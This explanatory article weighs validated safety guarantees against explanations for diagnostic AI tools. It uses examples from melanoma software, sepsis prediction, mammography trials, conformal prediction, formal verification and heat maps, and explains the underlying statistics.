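# Safety guarantees and explanations for diagnostic AI: which matters more in high-stakes clinical decisions

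## What is the dispute about, and what do its terms mean?

A diagnostic AI tool is software that uses machine learning to suggest a diagnosis, estimate a risk or recommend a next step for a patient. It learns from large numbers of past cases, and the most accurate tools use calculations that nobody can follow in full. Doctors, philosophers, lawyers and regulators disagree about what a doctor needs before she may act on the tool's output. Some hold that evidence of the tool's safety and reliability is enough, while others hold that she also needs to know why the tool reached its conclusion about that particular patient.

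Suppose a dermatologist examines a dark mole on a man's back with a dermoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows structures beneath the skin's surface, and thinks the mole is benign. The clinic's software analyses a photograph of it and flags probable melanoma, an aggressive skin cancer that doctors can usually cure if they catch it early. The dermatologist has to decide whether to remove the mole. Removing a harmless mole would leave the man with a scar and some worry and take up a hospital pathologist's time, but leaving a melanoma in place could kill him.

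Her own eye is good evidence, but it isn't conclusive. *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025) compared dermatologists' impressions of 792 lesions with the local pathologist's diagnosis. In 134 cases the dermatologist suspected melanoma and the pathologist dismissed it. In another 42, the pathologist found melanoma when the dermatologist's leading diagnosis was something else. Those patients were fortunate that their doctors still had enough doubt to take a biopsy.

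The label "probable melanoma" could reach her with additional information. She might get a measured error rate, such as the share of melanomas the tool caught in a trial. She might get a bound on errors, such as a guarantee that the tool misses no more than one cancer in ten on moles of the kind tested. She might see a heat map, which is the photograph with red over the areas that most influenced the output, or read a written rationale that mentions an irregular pigment network and a patch of blue-grey. She could have several of these at once, or none.

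### Black boxes and explanations

Her software is very likely a black box, meaning a model too complex for a person to follow how an input led to an output. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, classifies deep neural networks as black boxes, and most image software runs on them. A model can be a black box without being secret. Even if an engineer gave the dermatologist every number in the network, she still would not understand how it assessed the mole.

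An interpretable model is simple enough that its calculation serves as the explanation. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) gives decision trees and linear regression as examples. A model for assessing moles might add two points if a mole has changed, one if its border is irregular and one if it has several colours, and recommend removal at a total of three or more. A doctor who disagrees with the result can identify which part of the score she disputes.

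In this debate, an explanation is information about why the tool gave a particular output for a particular patient, rather than about what caused the disease. "Sunlight damaged the skin cells" may explain a melanoma, but it doesn't explain why the tool labelled the lesion a melanoma. Holm notes that people who ask for such explanations usually want a contrast, such as why the tool labelled the lesion a melanoma rather than a harmless keratosis.

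Black-box models are usually explained post hoc, which means that a second method produces the explanation afterwards by approximating the model. Heat maps are the standard example for images. For patient records, Abgrall and colleagues describe LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each factor contributed. An intensive care doctor might see a sepsis warning followed by "rising lactate, falling blood pressure". This list can look sensible but be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't reflect what actually produced the warning. A heat map that highlights the edge of a mole can be unfaithful too, and *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a 2026 review, warns against treating a heat map as proof that a model is clinically reliable.

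### Validation, error rates and guarantees

Validation means testing a tool on patients it was not built on, to measure how often it is right and check whether it is safe to use. Developers can do this cheaply with archived photographs, though results from curated archives often overstate the software's accuracy. Prospective studies, which collect images in the clinic as patients come in, are rarer. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) found eleven for melanoma that met its criteria, and only five of those gave usable figures for AI working alone. In the pooled results, the AI systems caught 80.9% of melanomas and dermatologists caught 78.6%. But the AI results ranged from 16.4% in one test to 100% in another, so the dermatologist can learn little from the word "validated" until she knows which patients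 the testers used and what they found.

That 80.9% is a sensitivity, the share of sick patients a tool flags. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag. A tool that flagged every mole would have 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity, so either number alone is close to useless.

DERM, for example, is a skin cancer tool from the London company Skin Analytics that hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) use to sort urgent referrals. NICE, the body that assesses health technologies for the NHS, weighs the evidence on DERM in its *Committee discussion*, which cites one real-world study with a sensitivity of 94.0% and a specificity of 73.3% for skin cancers of all kinds. The dermatologist wants to know how likely a flagged patient is to have cancer, which neither figure gives. That probability is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have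 the disease, and it depends on how common the disease is.

According to NICE, 6% of urgent skin referrals turn out to be cancer. Among 1,000 such lesions, 60 would be cancers, and at the study's rates DERM would flag about 56 of them, along with about 251 of the 940 harmless lesions. About 56 of its 307 flags would be correct, a positive predictive value of about 18%. In a clinic where half the lesions were cancers, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 78%.

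Mixing these numbers up is easy, and advertising doesn't help. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, the company's monitoring data have DERM ruling out skin cancer 99.5% of the time. If that means the share of discharged patients who are free of cancer, it is less impressive than it sounds. In the example above DERM clears about 693 lesions and 689 of them are harmless, which is also 99.5%, even though the tool has missed 6% of the cancers. Clearing every lesion unseen would be right 94% of the time. (The company puts the share of cancers DERM finds at about 98%, and that is the more informative claim.)

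Unlike a measured rate, a safety guarantee is a stated bound on a tool's errors or behaviour that holds under stated conditions and is backed by testing, statistics or proof. The 94.0% sensitivity had a 95% confidence interval from 84.7% to 98.1%, so a careful manufacturer could use those data to promise a sensitivity of 84%, but not 94%. The conditions matter as much as the number. The DERM studies excluded lesions on palms and soles, on mucous membranes, around nails or under hair, so a guarantee based on them doesn't cover a mole on the sole of a foot.

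### The Validation View and the Explanation View

Holm, who works at the University of Copenhagen, gave the two camps' positions their names and stated each as a conditional:

- *Validation View*: if a black-box tool has passed validation by the standards of safety and reliability that medicine sets for drugs and devices, then a clinician is justified in using its output in decision-making.
- *Explanation View*: if a clinician is justified in using a black-box output in a medical decision, then she must have had the offer of a post hoc explanation that lets her understand why the tool produced it.

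The Validation View holds that passing validation tests is sufficient to justify using a diagnostic tool. The Explanation View holds that an explanation is necessary, however good the test results. These views aren't opposites, since they conflict only over a tool that has passed validation and comes with no explanation.

So a person can reject both views. She might think that trials in distant hospitals don't justify acting on this patient's result, but that a local audit plus her own examination can, even without any account of the tool's reasons. A person can also want both kinds of assurance. Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI‑supported medical decision‑making*, argues for combining useful explanations with thorough validation in real clinics. That is compatible with the Explanation View, since one can hold that view without thinking an explanation is enough by itself.

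Holm defends the Explanation View but ends up with a weaker position than the one he defines. He allows that a clinician may sometimes be justified in deferring to a tool simply because of its validated accuracy, and asks for an explanation where doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. Taken literally, that concession is inconsistent with his definition, which requires an explanation for every justified use. Both definitions also apply only to black boxes, so a hospital can avoid the dispute by buying an interpretable model, though that model may be less accurate.

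Defenders of validation point to drugs that work by unknown mechanisms, while defenders of explanation point to doctors' duty to weigh evidence with their patients. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications from a six-year period and found no consensus or trend towards one.

### Deploying a tool, being justified, and acting

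Much of this literature is about whether doctors can "trust" AI. Holm finds the word confusing, because it covers both relying on something that works and the kind of trust that only a being with motives can deserve. The word also blurs three questions that need different evidence.

A regulator or a hospital decides whether a tool is safe to deploy for a population of patients, and can attach conditions to its use. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allows the NHS to use DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence. For people with black or brown skin, it also calls for a review by a health professional, because the studies included very few such patients.

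Holm's two views are answers to the question of whether a doctor is justified in acting on a particular output. That question concerns the doctor's own reasons at the time. The dermatologist may know that the man's mole has looked the same for twenty years, or that the photograph is blurred. A tool can be safe to deploy and still give an output that she would be wrong to follow, for instance because someone has used it on the sole of a foot.

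Whether she will act on the output is a matter of psychology. NICE records that at two NHS hospital trusts, clinicians giving a second opinion overturned 40% to 50% of the cases that DERM had marked as fit for discharge. That figure doesn't show who was right, but it does show that approval of a tool doesn't mean clinicians will follow it. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, most of whom had used AI. Many preferred to make up their own minds first and consult the software afterwards for reassurance. One dermatologist would cut out a worrying mole even if the AI called it benign. The case on the man's back is the reverse, since the concern there comes from the software.

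In the same interviews, some clinicians wanted to understand how the AI arrives at its decisions, but they may not have been asking for explanations of individual decisions. When one dermatologist listed what that understanding would take, she or he named the training data, the image processing, the sensitivity and specificity, the clinical validation and the known limits. Nearly all of this is information about the tool in general, and very little of it would show why the tool flagged a particular mole.

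### The tools now in use

Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) counted 1,039 tools for clinical imaging among the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised, nearly 80% of the total. Their outputs are often simple. DERM picks one label from a fixed list of seven, running from melanoma to benign. IDx-DR, an eye-screening tool that Holm uses as an example in *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare*, has two possible results for a usable picture: refer the patient to an eye specialist, or screen again in 12 months. Other tools work from signals and records. Abgrall and colleagues describe one that predicts a drop in blood pressure during surgery from the shape of the pulse wave. Its output has no straightforward physiological explanation.

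Language models are newer, and they write prose. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* describes a study of OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians' typed questions. The service had 355 active users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026, and 13.9% of physicians' queries were about diagnosis. A language model can give reasons as fluently as it gives a diagnosis. Reasons written out step by step, before or with the answer, are called a chain of thought, and they can read much like a colleague's note. But a chain of thought is still an output of the black box, so its faithfulness is as open to question as a heat map's.

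Some tools now act with no doctor in between. Stanciuc reports that DERM is going live this autumn in all 18 NHS trusts in the South East of England, where it can discharge a patient whose lesion it labels benign before any dermatologist has looked. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to consider starting with a second human reading and to move to autonomous use once they are confident in how they run it. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) covers a study of 8,391 patients who went through such a pathway at two hospital sites. When asked, 86% consented to an autonomous decision, and the hospitals discharged 31% of patients at one site and 25% at the other on the software's result alone. In the United States, UpDoc (2026) announced FDA clearance for a system that uses language models to talk to patients and adjusts their insulin within physician-approved limits.

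Lesions that DERM flags still go to a dermatologist, so the dilemma over the man's mole remains in those cases. No clinician weighs the output for patients it clears, so Holm's two views don't apply, and everything depends on whether the tool was safe to deploy. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* objects that many arguments for explanations confuse unexplained AI with automated decision-making, and it sees no need for explanations where a clinician remains in charge. But it rejects black boxes that decide alone, on grounds of fundamental rights and fair procedure, and this includes a black box that discharges patients without a clinician seeing them.

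## What can a safety guarantee promise about a diagnostic AI tool?

The evidence that a tool such as DERM is safe might be a study at another hospital, a statistical limit on the share of dangerous errors, or a mathematical proof about how the network behaves. A proof is the strictest of these, but proofs so far address much narrower questions than whether a patient has cancer.

### Testing a tool on another hospital's patients

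External validation means testing a tool on patients from a hospital that was not involved in building it. Other hospitals can learn from the results how often the tool was right on those patients, given the alert threshold and the definition of the disease used in the test. Each hospital then has to judge whether its own patients are similar enough for the figures to apply to them.

One well-known failure is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health records, released the model in 2018 to score hospital patients for their risk and alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at the University of Michigan on 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital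 stays. The counts appear in NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by the US government institute that supported the research. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases of sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, yet raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients. If that 18% holds for hospital stays, about 6,900 stays had an alert and 843 of them involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of about 12%.

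The usual summary measure for such a model is the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. The Michigan team measured 0.63, while Epic's own figures went as high as 0.83. (The NHLBI page turns the 0.63 into "63% effective", which is a mistake, since the model found only a third of the cases.)

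Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but objects that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes alone. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) later reported a more worrying problem. Using only data collected before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment, the model did no better than chance. Orders for antibiotics were among its inputs, so a high score could mean that a doctor already suspected an infection. The model was a penalised logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum. Anyone with access to the weights could have seen how much an antibiotic order counted, but the model was proprietary.

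Its accuracy also depended heavily on where and when hospitals used it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs in external tests ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a jump in alerts at the start of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. This is distribution shift, where the patients a tool is used on differ from those it was tested on.

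Epic released a second model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new model beat the old one at every site. With the alert threshold at each site set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model.

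The score threshold needed to reach that 60% sensitivity was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases, and it could not have predicted this from the published AUCs. The 60% also leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within their first hour and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores at that stage. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there to about 42%.

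By August 2025, before anyone had published an external validation of the new model across several centres, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were already using it, according to Epic's figures in the same study. More than 100 organisations were still using the old model. In a statement to TechTarget, an Epic spokesperson cited the 2026 study as independent validation and pointed out that most of the earlier criticism concerned first-generation models. Both points are fair, but the validation came about four years after the new model's release. Prospective studies of melanoma software are scarce too.

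### Randomised trials

A validation study shows how well a tool's output matches the diagnosis. It doesn't show whether patients do better when doctors have the tool, since doctors may ignore a good alert or have spotted the problem anyway. A randomised trial can show this because chance determines which patients get the tool, so the groups should otherwise be alike.

MASAI, a trial within Sweden's breast screening programme, provides some of the best evidence for any diagnostic AI tool. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, software scored each mammogram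 from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers found after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Screening misses some of these, and others grow afterwards. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, so it aimed to rule out that the new method was worse than the old by more than a set margin, in this case 20%. At the standard group's rate, that margin would allow about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women.

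There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Since 1.18 is below 1.20, the trial met its aim. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, so the trial did not show that AI reduces them, despite AusDoc's headline.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% without AI to 80.5% with it, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the group without AI. Combined with the sensitivity percentages, these counts imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%, so most of the gain comes from finding more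 cancers at screening. Finding them early may well save lives, but some might never have caused symptoms, and a two-year follow-up can't show how many.

This is a strong guarantee for a screening programme, and it didn't require explaining any of the risk scores. But it applies to the whole workflow, which cut the radiologists' reading by 44% and still had at least one of them read every mammogram. It doesn't support letting the software clear women on its own. The trial also can't separate the effect of the risk score from that of the marks on the image, which gave the radiologists some idea of what the software had reacted to.

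### How many cases does a guarantee need?

A hospital testing a new tool may have only a few dozen severe cases, and the tool may get all of them right. A short calculation shows how much evidence of safety that result provides.

Let p be the tool's true error rate on severe cases, such as the share of melanomas it would call benign. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tool that misses one melanoma in twenty (p = 0.05) has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of a perfect record on 20 melanomas, so such a record is weak evidence that the tool is safe.

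To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p, the tester needs enough cases that a tool with error rate p would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect record:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.05 the right-hand side is 58.4, so the tester needs 59 cases. For p = 0.01 it is 298.1, so she needs 299. When p is small, the number of cases is approximately 3/p, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

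Errors push the numbers up quickly. The same reasoning, with the chance of seeing at most one or at most two errors in place of none, gives these minimum numbers of severe cases:

| Errors seen | To bound the error rate below 5% | To bound it below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

Only severe cases count towards these totals, because correctly clearing harmless moles doesn't show how often the tool misses cancers. Severe cases are scarce. Cancer is found in 6% of urgent skin referrals, so a hospital would need about 5,000 referrals to collect 299 cancers, and many more to collect 299 melanomas.

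The calculation also assumes that the cases are a fair sample of those the tool will be used on, that the reference diagnoses are right, and that the tester fixed the tool and its threshold before looking at the results. If she tries twenty thresholds and reports the one with no errors, luck may explain much of that result, and 59 cases are no longer enough.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single one, and the set is larger when the tool is less certain. The output therefore reflects the tool's uncertainty about each patient, whereas an overall error rate is one figure for all patients. The usual version is called split conformal prediction.

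1. The developer trains a model that assigns a probability to each possible diagnosis, and then freezes it.
2. She takes n further cases with known diagnoses, the calibration set. For each case she computes a score that is high when the model gave the true diagnosis a low probability. The simplest score is one minus that probability.
3. She chooses α, the share of sets that may leave out the true diagnosis, such as 0.1. She then sorts the n scores from lowest to highest and takes as her cutoff the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases and α = 0.1 this is the 90th score.
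4. For a new patient, the software computes the score that each possible diagnosis would get if it were the true one, and keeps every diagnosis whose score is at or below the cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.80, so the software keeps every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. For the mole on the man's back, the model might give melanoma 45%, a harmless mole 35%, a keratosis 15% and everything else 5%. The dermatologist would see the set "melanoma or harmless mole".

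With X for the new patient's image, Y for the true diagnosis and C(X) for the set, the guarantee is:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that the new patient and the calibration cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. If so, the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 99 calibration cases there are 100 places, and in 90 of them the score is at or below the cutoff, so the set includes the true diagnosis. The guarantee holds however accurate the model is, though a poor model produces longer sets. It can fail without warning if new patients differ from the calibration cases, for example because of a new camera or a different mix of referrals.

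Coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the correct answer, is also an average over calibration sets. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, point out that a hospital would normally calibrate once and then use the same cutoff for every patient, so if an unlucky calibration set puts coverage below the target, it stays there. They tested this on the task of recognising nine tissue types in images of colon tissue. With a 90% target, 19% of the ten-case calibration sets gave coverage below 85%. The shortfall disappeared only when the calibration sets reached 200 cases.

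The 19% is close to the theoretical value. With ten cases, the rule sets the cutoff at the highest of the ten scores. Coverage falls below 85% when all ten scores lie in the lowest 85% of scores across all patients, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or just under 20%. Kladny and colleagues recommend a stricter guarantee that limits the chance that a particular calibration set gives too little coverage, but it is informative only when the set is large.

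Even with a huge calibration set, 90% coverage is an average over patients, so it can hide very low coverage for a small group. Among 1,000 urgent skin referrals with 60 cancers and 940 harmless lesions, coverage is exactly 90% if the prediction sets include the correct diagnosis for 893 of the harmless lesions but only 7 of the cancers.

A developer can guard against this by calibrating on the cancers separately, if she has enough of them. In *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) group patients by the action the method recommends and require the guarantee to hold within each group. They worry that a method can look safe overall but do badly when it recommends surgery, because its low-risk decisions offset those errors. Under their approach, a skin clinic would have one guarantee for the patients it sends home and another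 for those it operates on.

These guarantees are more useful, but they are still averages, just over smaller groups. The man with the mole belongs to many groups at once, such as men of his age, moles on the back, and blurred photographs, and coverage may differ in each. A group narrowed to him alone would contain no calibration cases. So the dermatologist can't read "90%" as the probability that this set is right for this man, particularly if she knows something about him that the software doesn't.

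### Limits on harmful actions

A set can also contain the right diagnosis and still lead to the wrong action. If a patient with melanoma is sent to routine follow-up because the set was "melanoma or harmless mole", the case still counts as a success in the coverage statistics. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026) therefore bounds harmful actions directly.

The guarantee requires a list of severe diagnoses and the actions that would be harmful for them. For skin images, melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma count as severe, and routine follow-up counts as harmful. For chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, all three abnormal labels count as severe, and taking no action counts as harmful. The guarantee is meant to limit the severe-action error rate, which is the probability of a harmful action given that the patient has a severe condition.

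For each image x, the software considers every possible set S of diagnoses. It knows which action would follow from each set, and it picks the set with the lowest value of

ρ(S) − β · p(S | x) + γ · p(severe | x) · h(S).

The first term, ρ(S), is a cautious estimate of the loss from the action that the set leads to. The second rewards sets that contain the likely diagnoses. The third is a penalty that grows with the model's probability of severe disease. It applies only to actions that are harmful for severe cases, because h(S) is 1 for those actions and 0 otherwise. Setting γ to zero removes the penalty and gives an earlier method. Different values of β and γ produce different candidate policies, and Li and Yu test all of them on held-out cases.

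On the chest X-rays, the penalty cut the severe-action error rate from 4.68% to 0.54%, averaged over ten random choices of calibration cases. But it also raised the average loss of the decisions, on a scale that reflects experts' preferences, from 0.391 to 1.181. Taking the safest action for everyone would have raised it to 2.935.

An observed rate of 0.54% is not enough for a guarantee. Li and Yu certify a limit only if a statistical upper bound on the error rate falls below it, and they make the bound stricter for every additional policy and patient group they test. With this correction, certifying that severe-action errors on the chest X-rays are below 1% would take 1,233 severe cases even if the tool made no errors, compared with 299 for a single test. They had only 366 severe cases, and the upper bound was 4.69%, so they could certify a limit of 5% but not 1%, although the policy's error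 rate on the test images was 0.50%. Testing just one policy chosen in advance would have lowered the requirement to 459 cases, which was still more than they had.

The skin images show how an overall guarantee can leave out a rare disease. Li and Yu certified the 5% limit for all severe cases together and for melanoma, which had 302 cases. They declined to certify it for squamous cell carcinoma, which had 42 cases and no errors, because the corrected upper bound was 21.6%. Even the uncorrected bound was 6.9%, since getting below 5% takes at least 59 cases with no errors. A doctor who read only "certified at 5%" might assume that this covered squamous cell carcinoma too. Similarly, in a set of eye photographs, 65 severe cases with no errors gave a bound of 13.2%.

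Refusing to certify seems the right response to so little data, and it is less misleading than reporting "0% errors". But the method's guarantees depend on choices that people make beforehand. When Li and Yu halved the penalties they had assigned to harmful actions on severe X-ray cases, none of the candidate policies met the 1% limit, even on the raw counts. When they added a low-penalty option to refer the patient to a specialist, the software referred everyone. That policy makes no severe-action errors, but it wouldn't help a hospital that bought the tool to reduce referrals. The sets for the skin images were also long, averaging about six of the eight possible diagnoses. All of these results come from archived images and modelled actions, so it is still unknown whether patients would do better.

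### Mathematical proof

The guarantees discussed so far all extrapolate from a sample of cases. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a network behaves in a stated way on every input of a stated kind. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues explain in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that such a proof needs a specification, which consists of a condition on the input and a condition that the output must then satisfy.

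For images, the usual specification is local robustness. If x is an image and f(x) is the label the network gives it, the network is locally robust at x when

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε.

The guarantee is that no change of at most ε per pixel can alter the image's label. Testing can't establish this because there are too many altered images to try. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, and if each can become one level brighter, become one level darker or stay the same, there are more than 10³⁷⁴ possibilities. A verification program instead uses the network's equations to search for an altered image that would change the label. It can prove that there is none, find one (a counterexample), or run out of time.

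A variant called targeted robustness might suit medicine better. It rules out only a particular wrong label, as Grese and Pasareanu describe in *Verification of the learned model*. For a skin tool, a developer could try to prove that no small change to a given melanoma image makes the tool label it "benign", without also trying to rule out confusion between two kinds of harmless lesion.

Researchers have obtained such proofs for small medical networks. In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam trained simple networks on chest X-rays and skin images that had been shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. For each test, they ran two verification programs on 20 correctly classified images. The programs proved that the label was stable for many images, and they never contradicted each other when both reached an answer. But the networks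 were mediocre, with about 83% accuracy on the X-rays and about 70% on the skin images.

The same study also tested a more realistic change, in which the whole image becomes lighter or darker, as it might with a different exposure. For one of the X-ray networks, the two programs reported 23 counterexamples under brightness changes and one under independent changes to the pixels. But the brightness shifts went up to ten levels out of 255, while the pixel limits went only to five. At equal limits, brightness is no harder a test, because a proof that covers independent changes of up to five levels per pixel also covers a uniform shift of five levels. A proof can therefore be valid and still cover a smaller change than an ordinary difference between two X-ray machines.

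The results of such proofs also tend to vary from one training run to the next. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to read handwritten digits. The networks differed only in the random numbers used in training, and all were more than 99% accurate. At one setting, the share of images for which a verifier could prove robustness averaged 54% across the networks, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network's robustness can be proved, and a manufacturer who retrains a tool has to redo the proofs.

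Network size is the other obstacle. According to Dolcetti and colleagues, the networks in the field's main competition have between a few hundred and a few million parameters, while large language models can have hundreds of billions. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) present a verification program that can't yet handle attention, the mechanism language models rely on. They also found exact proof impossible for networks that outline the lungs on full X-ray images, so they offer a probabilistic guarantee for these networks, based on conformal prediction. They demonstrated this approach on a network that detects everyday objects, and could state with 99.9% confidence that its output stays within computed limits for at least 99.9% of altered images.

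That takes 9,230 samples for each property. A computer can make that many altered images in minutes, whereas a clinic may take years to collect 299 melanomas. But the samples are variants of an existing image, not new patients, so the guarantee covers only small changes to an image. A probabilistic guarantee may be the more sensible goal for medical images anyway. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) argues that trustworthiness is better judged by how often realistic disturbances change the label than by whether the worst imaginable disturbance can change it.

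### Why nobody can prove that a diagnosis is correct

Faster computers and better verification programs will extend these proofs to larger networks, but they won't prove that the tool's diagnoses are correct. That would require a specification giving the correct diagnosis for every possible photograph, and nobody can write one, because whether the man has melanoma depends on the cells in his back. Two lesions can look the same in a photograph and get different diagnoses under the microscope, so no rule based only on the pixels can be right about both.

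Nobody has a precise rule for which arrangements of pixels are melanoma, so developers train neural networks on examples that doctors have labelled. The doctors disagree with one another, as the comparison of dermatologists and pathologists showed. If someone did write such a rule, it would itself be a diagnostic tool, and a proof that the network follows it would leave open whether the rule is right.

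Local robustness avoids the problem by requiring only that the network's label stay the same under small changes to the image, whether or not the label is correct. A network that answers "benign" to every photograph is locally robust everywhere, for any ε, and misses every cancer. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam already knew the correct labels, so they could choose images that their networks had classified correctly. The dermatologist doesn't know the correct label for the man's mole, so from a proof of robustness at his photograph she would learn only that slightly different photographs would have got the same label. Finding out how often the tool's labels match the disease requires comparing them with biopsy results from real patients, in numbers like those in the table above.

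## What does an explanation reveal about how the tool reached its conclusion?

Even with any of these guarantees, the dermatologist would not know why the software flagged the man's mole. An explanation is supposed to give the reason, and it can be judged on its plausibility, which is how far it convinces a reader, and its faithfulness, which is how far it reflects what the model did. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (a 2026 paper on predicting dementia) takes these two standards from the computer scientists Jacovi and Goldberg. The dermatologist can judge plausibility at a glance, since she can see whether the red area of a heat map lies on an irregular border. But to judge faithfulness, she would already need to know how the network arrived at its output, which is what she wanted the explanation to tell her.

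### Heat maps

Many heat maps in medicine come from a method called Grad-CAM. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, applied it to DenseNet-121, a widely used image network that they had trained to read chest X-rays. It works as follows:

1. The network reduces the X-ray to a grid of 10 by 10 cells, with 1,024 numbers per cell. Each number measures how strongly a pattern that the network learned in training is present in that part of the image.
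2. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a disease, such as pneumonia, would rise if each of the 1,024 patterns were slightly stronger. These are the weights.
3. In each cell, it multiplies the 1,024 numbers by their weights and adds up the results.
4. It sets negative totals to zero, enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours the highest totals red.

In this network, the score for a disease is the average of the 100 totals from step 3, times a fixed scale, plus a constant, so the totals are an exact breakdown of the network's last step. But step 4 deletes any evidence against the disease, and step 3 merges 1,024 patterns into one number. A doctor can see that a cell added a lot to the score, but not which patterns were responsible or what they correspond to in the patient's chest.

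A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the network, but not which feature in that part it responded to (Grote, 2023, *The Allure of Simplicity*). Critics call this the interpretability gap. If the edge of the man's mole is red, the network may have responded to the irregular border, a hair, or a reflection from the dermoscope. The dermatologist will probably assume it was the border, because that is what she would have looked at herself. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explanations but accepts that when a map highlights a kidney, nobody can be sure that the network responded to the kidney's shape.

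### Feature attributions

For patient records, the usual explanation is a list of features with a number for each. LIME produces one by making many altered copies of the patient's data and recording the black box's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, prioritizing the fit for copies closest to the real patient. In Grote's toy example, the explanation for a kidney failure warning lists advanced age at 25%, high blood pressure at 20% and high creatinine at 15%.

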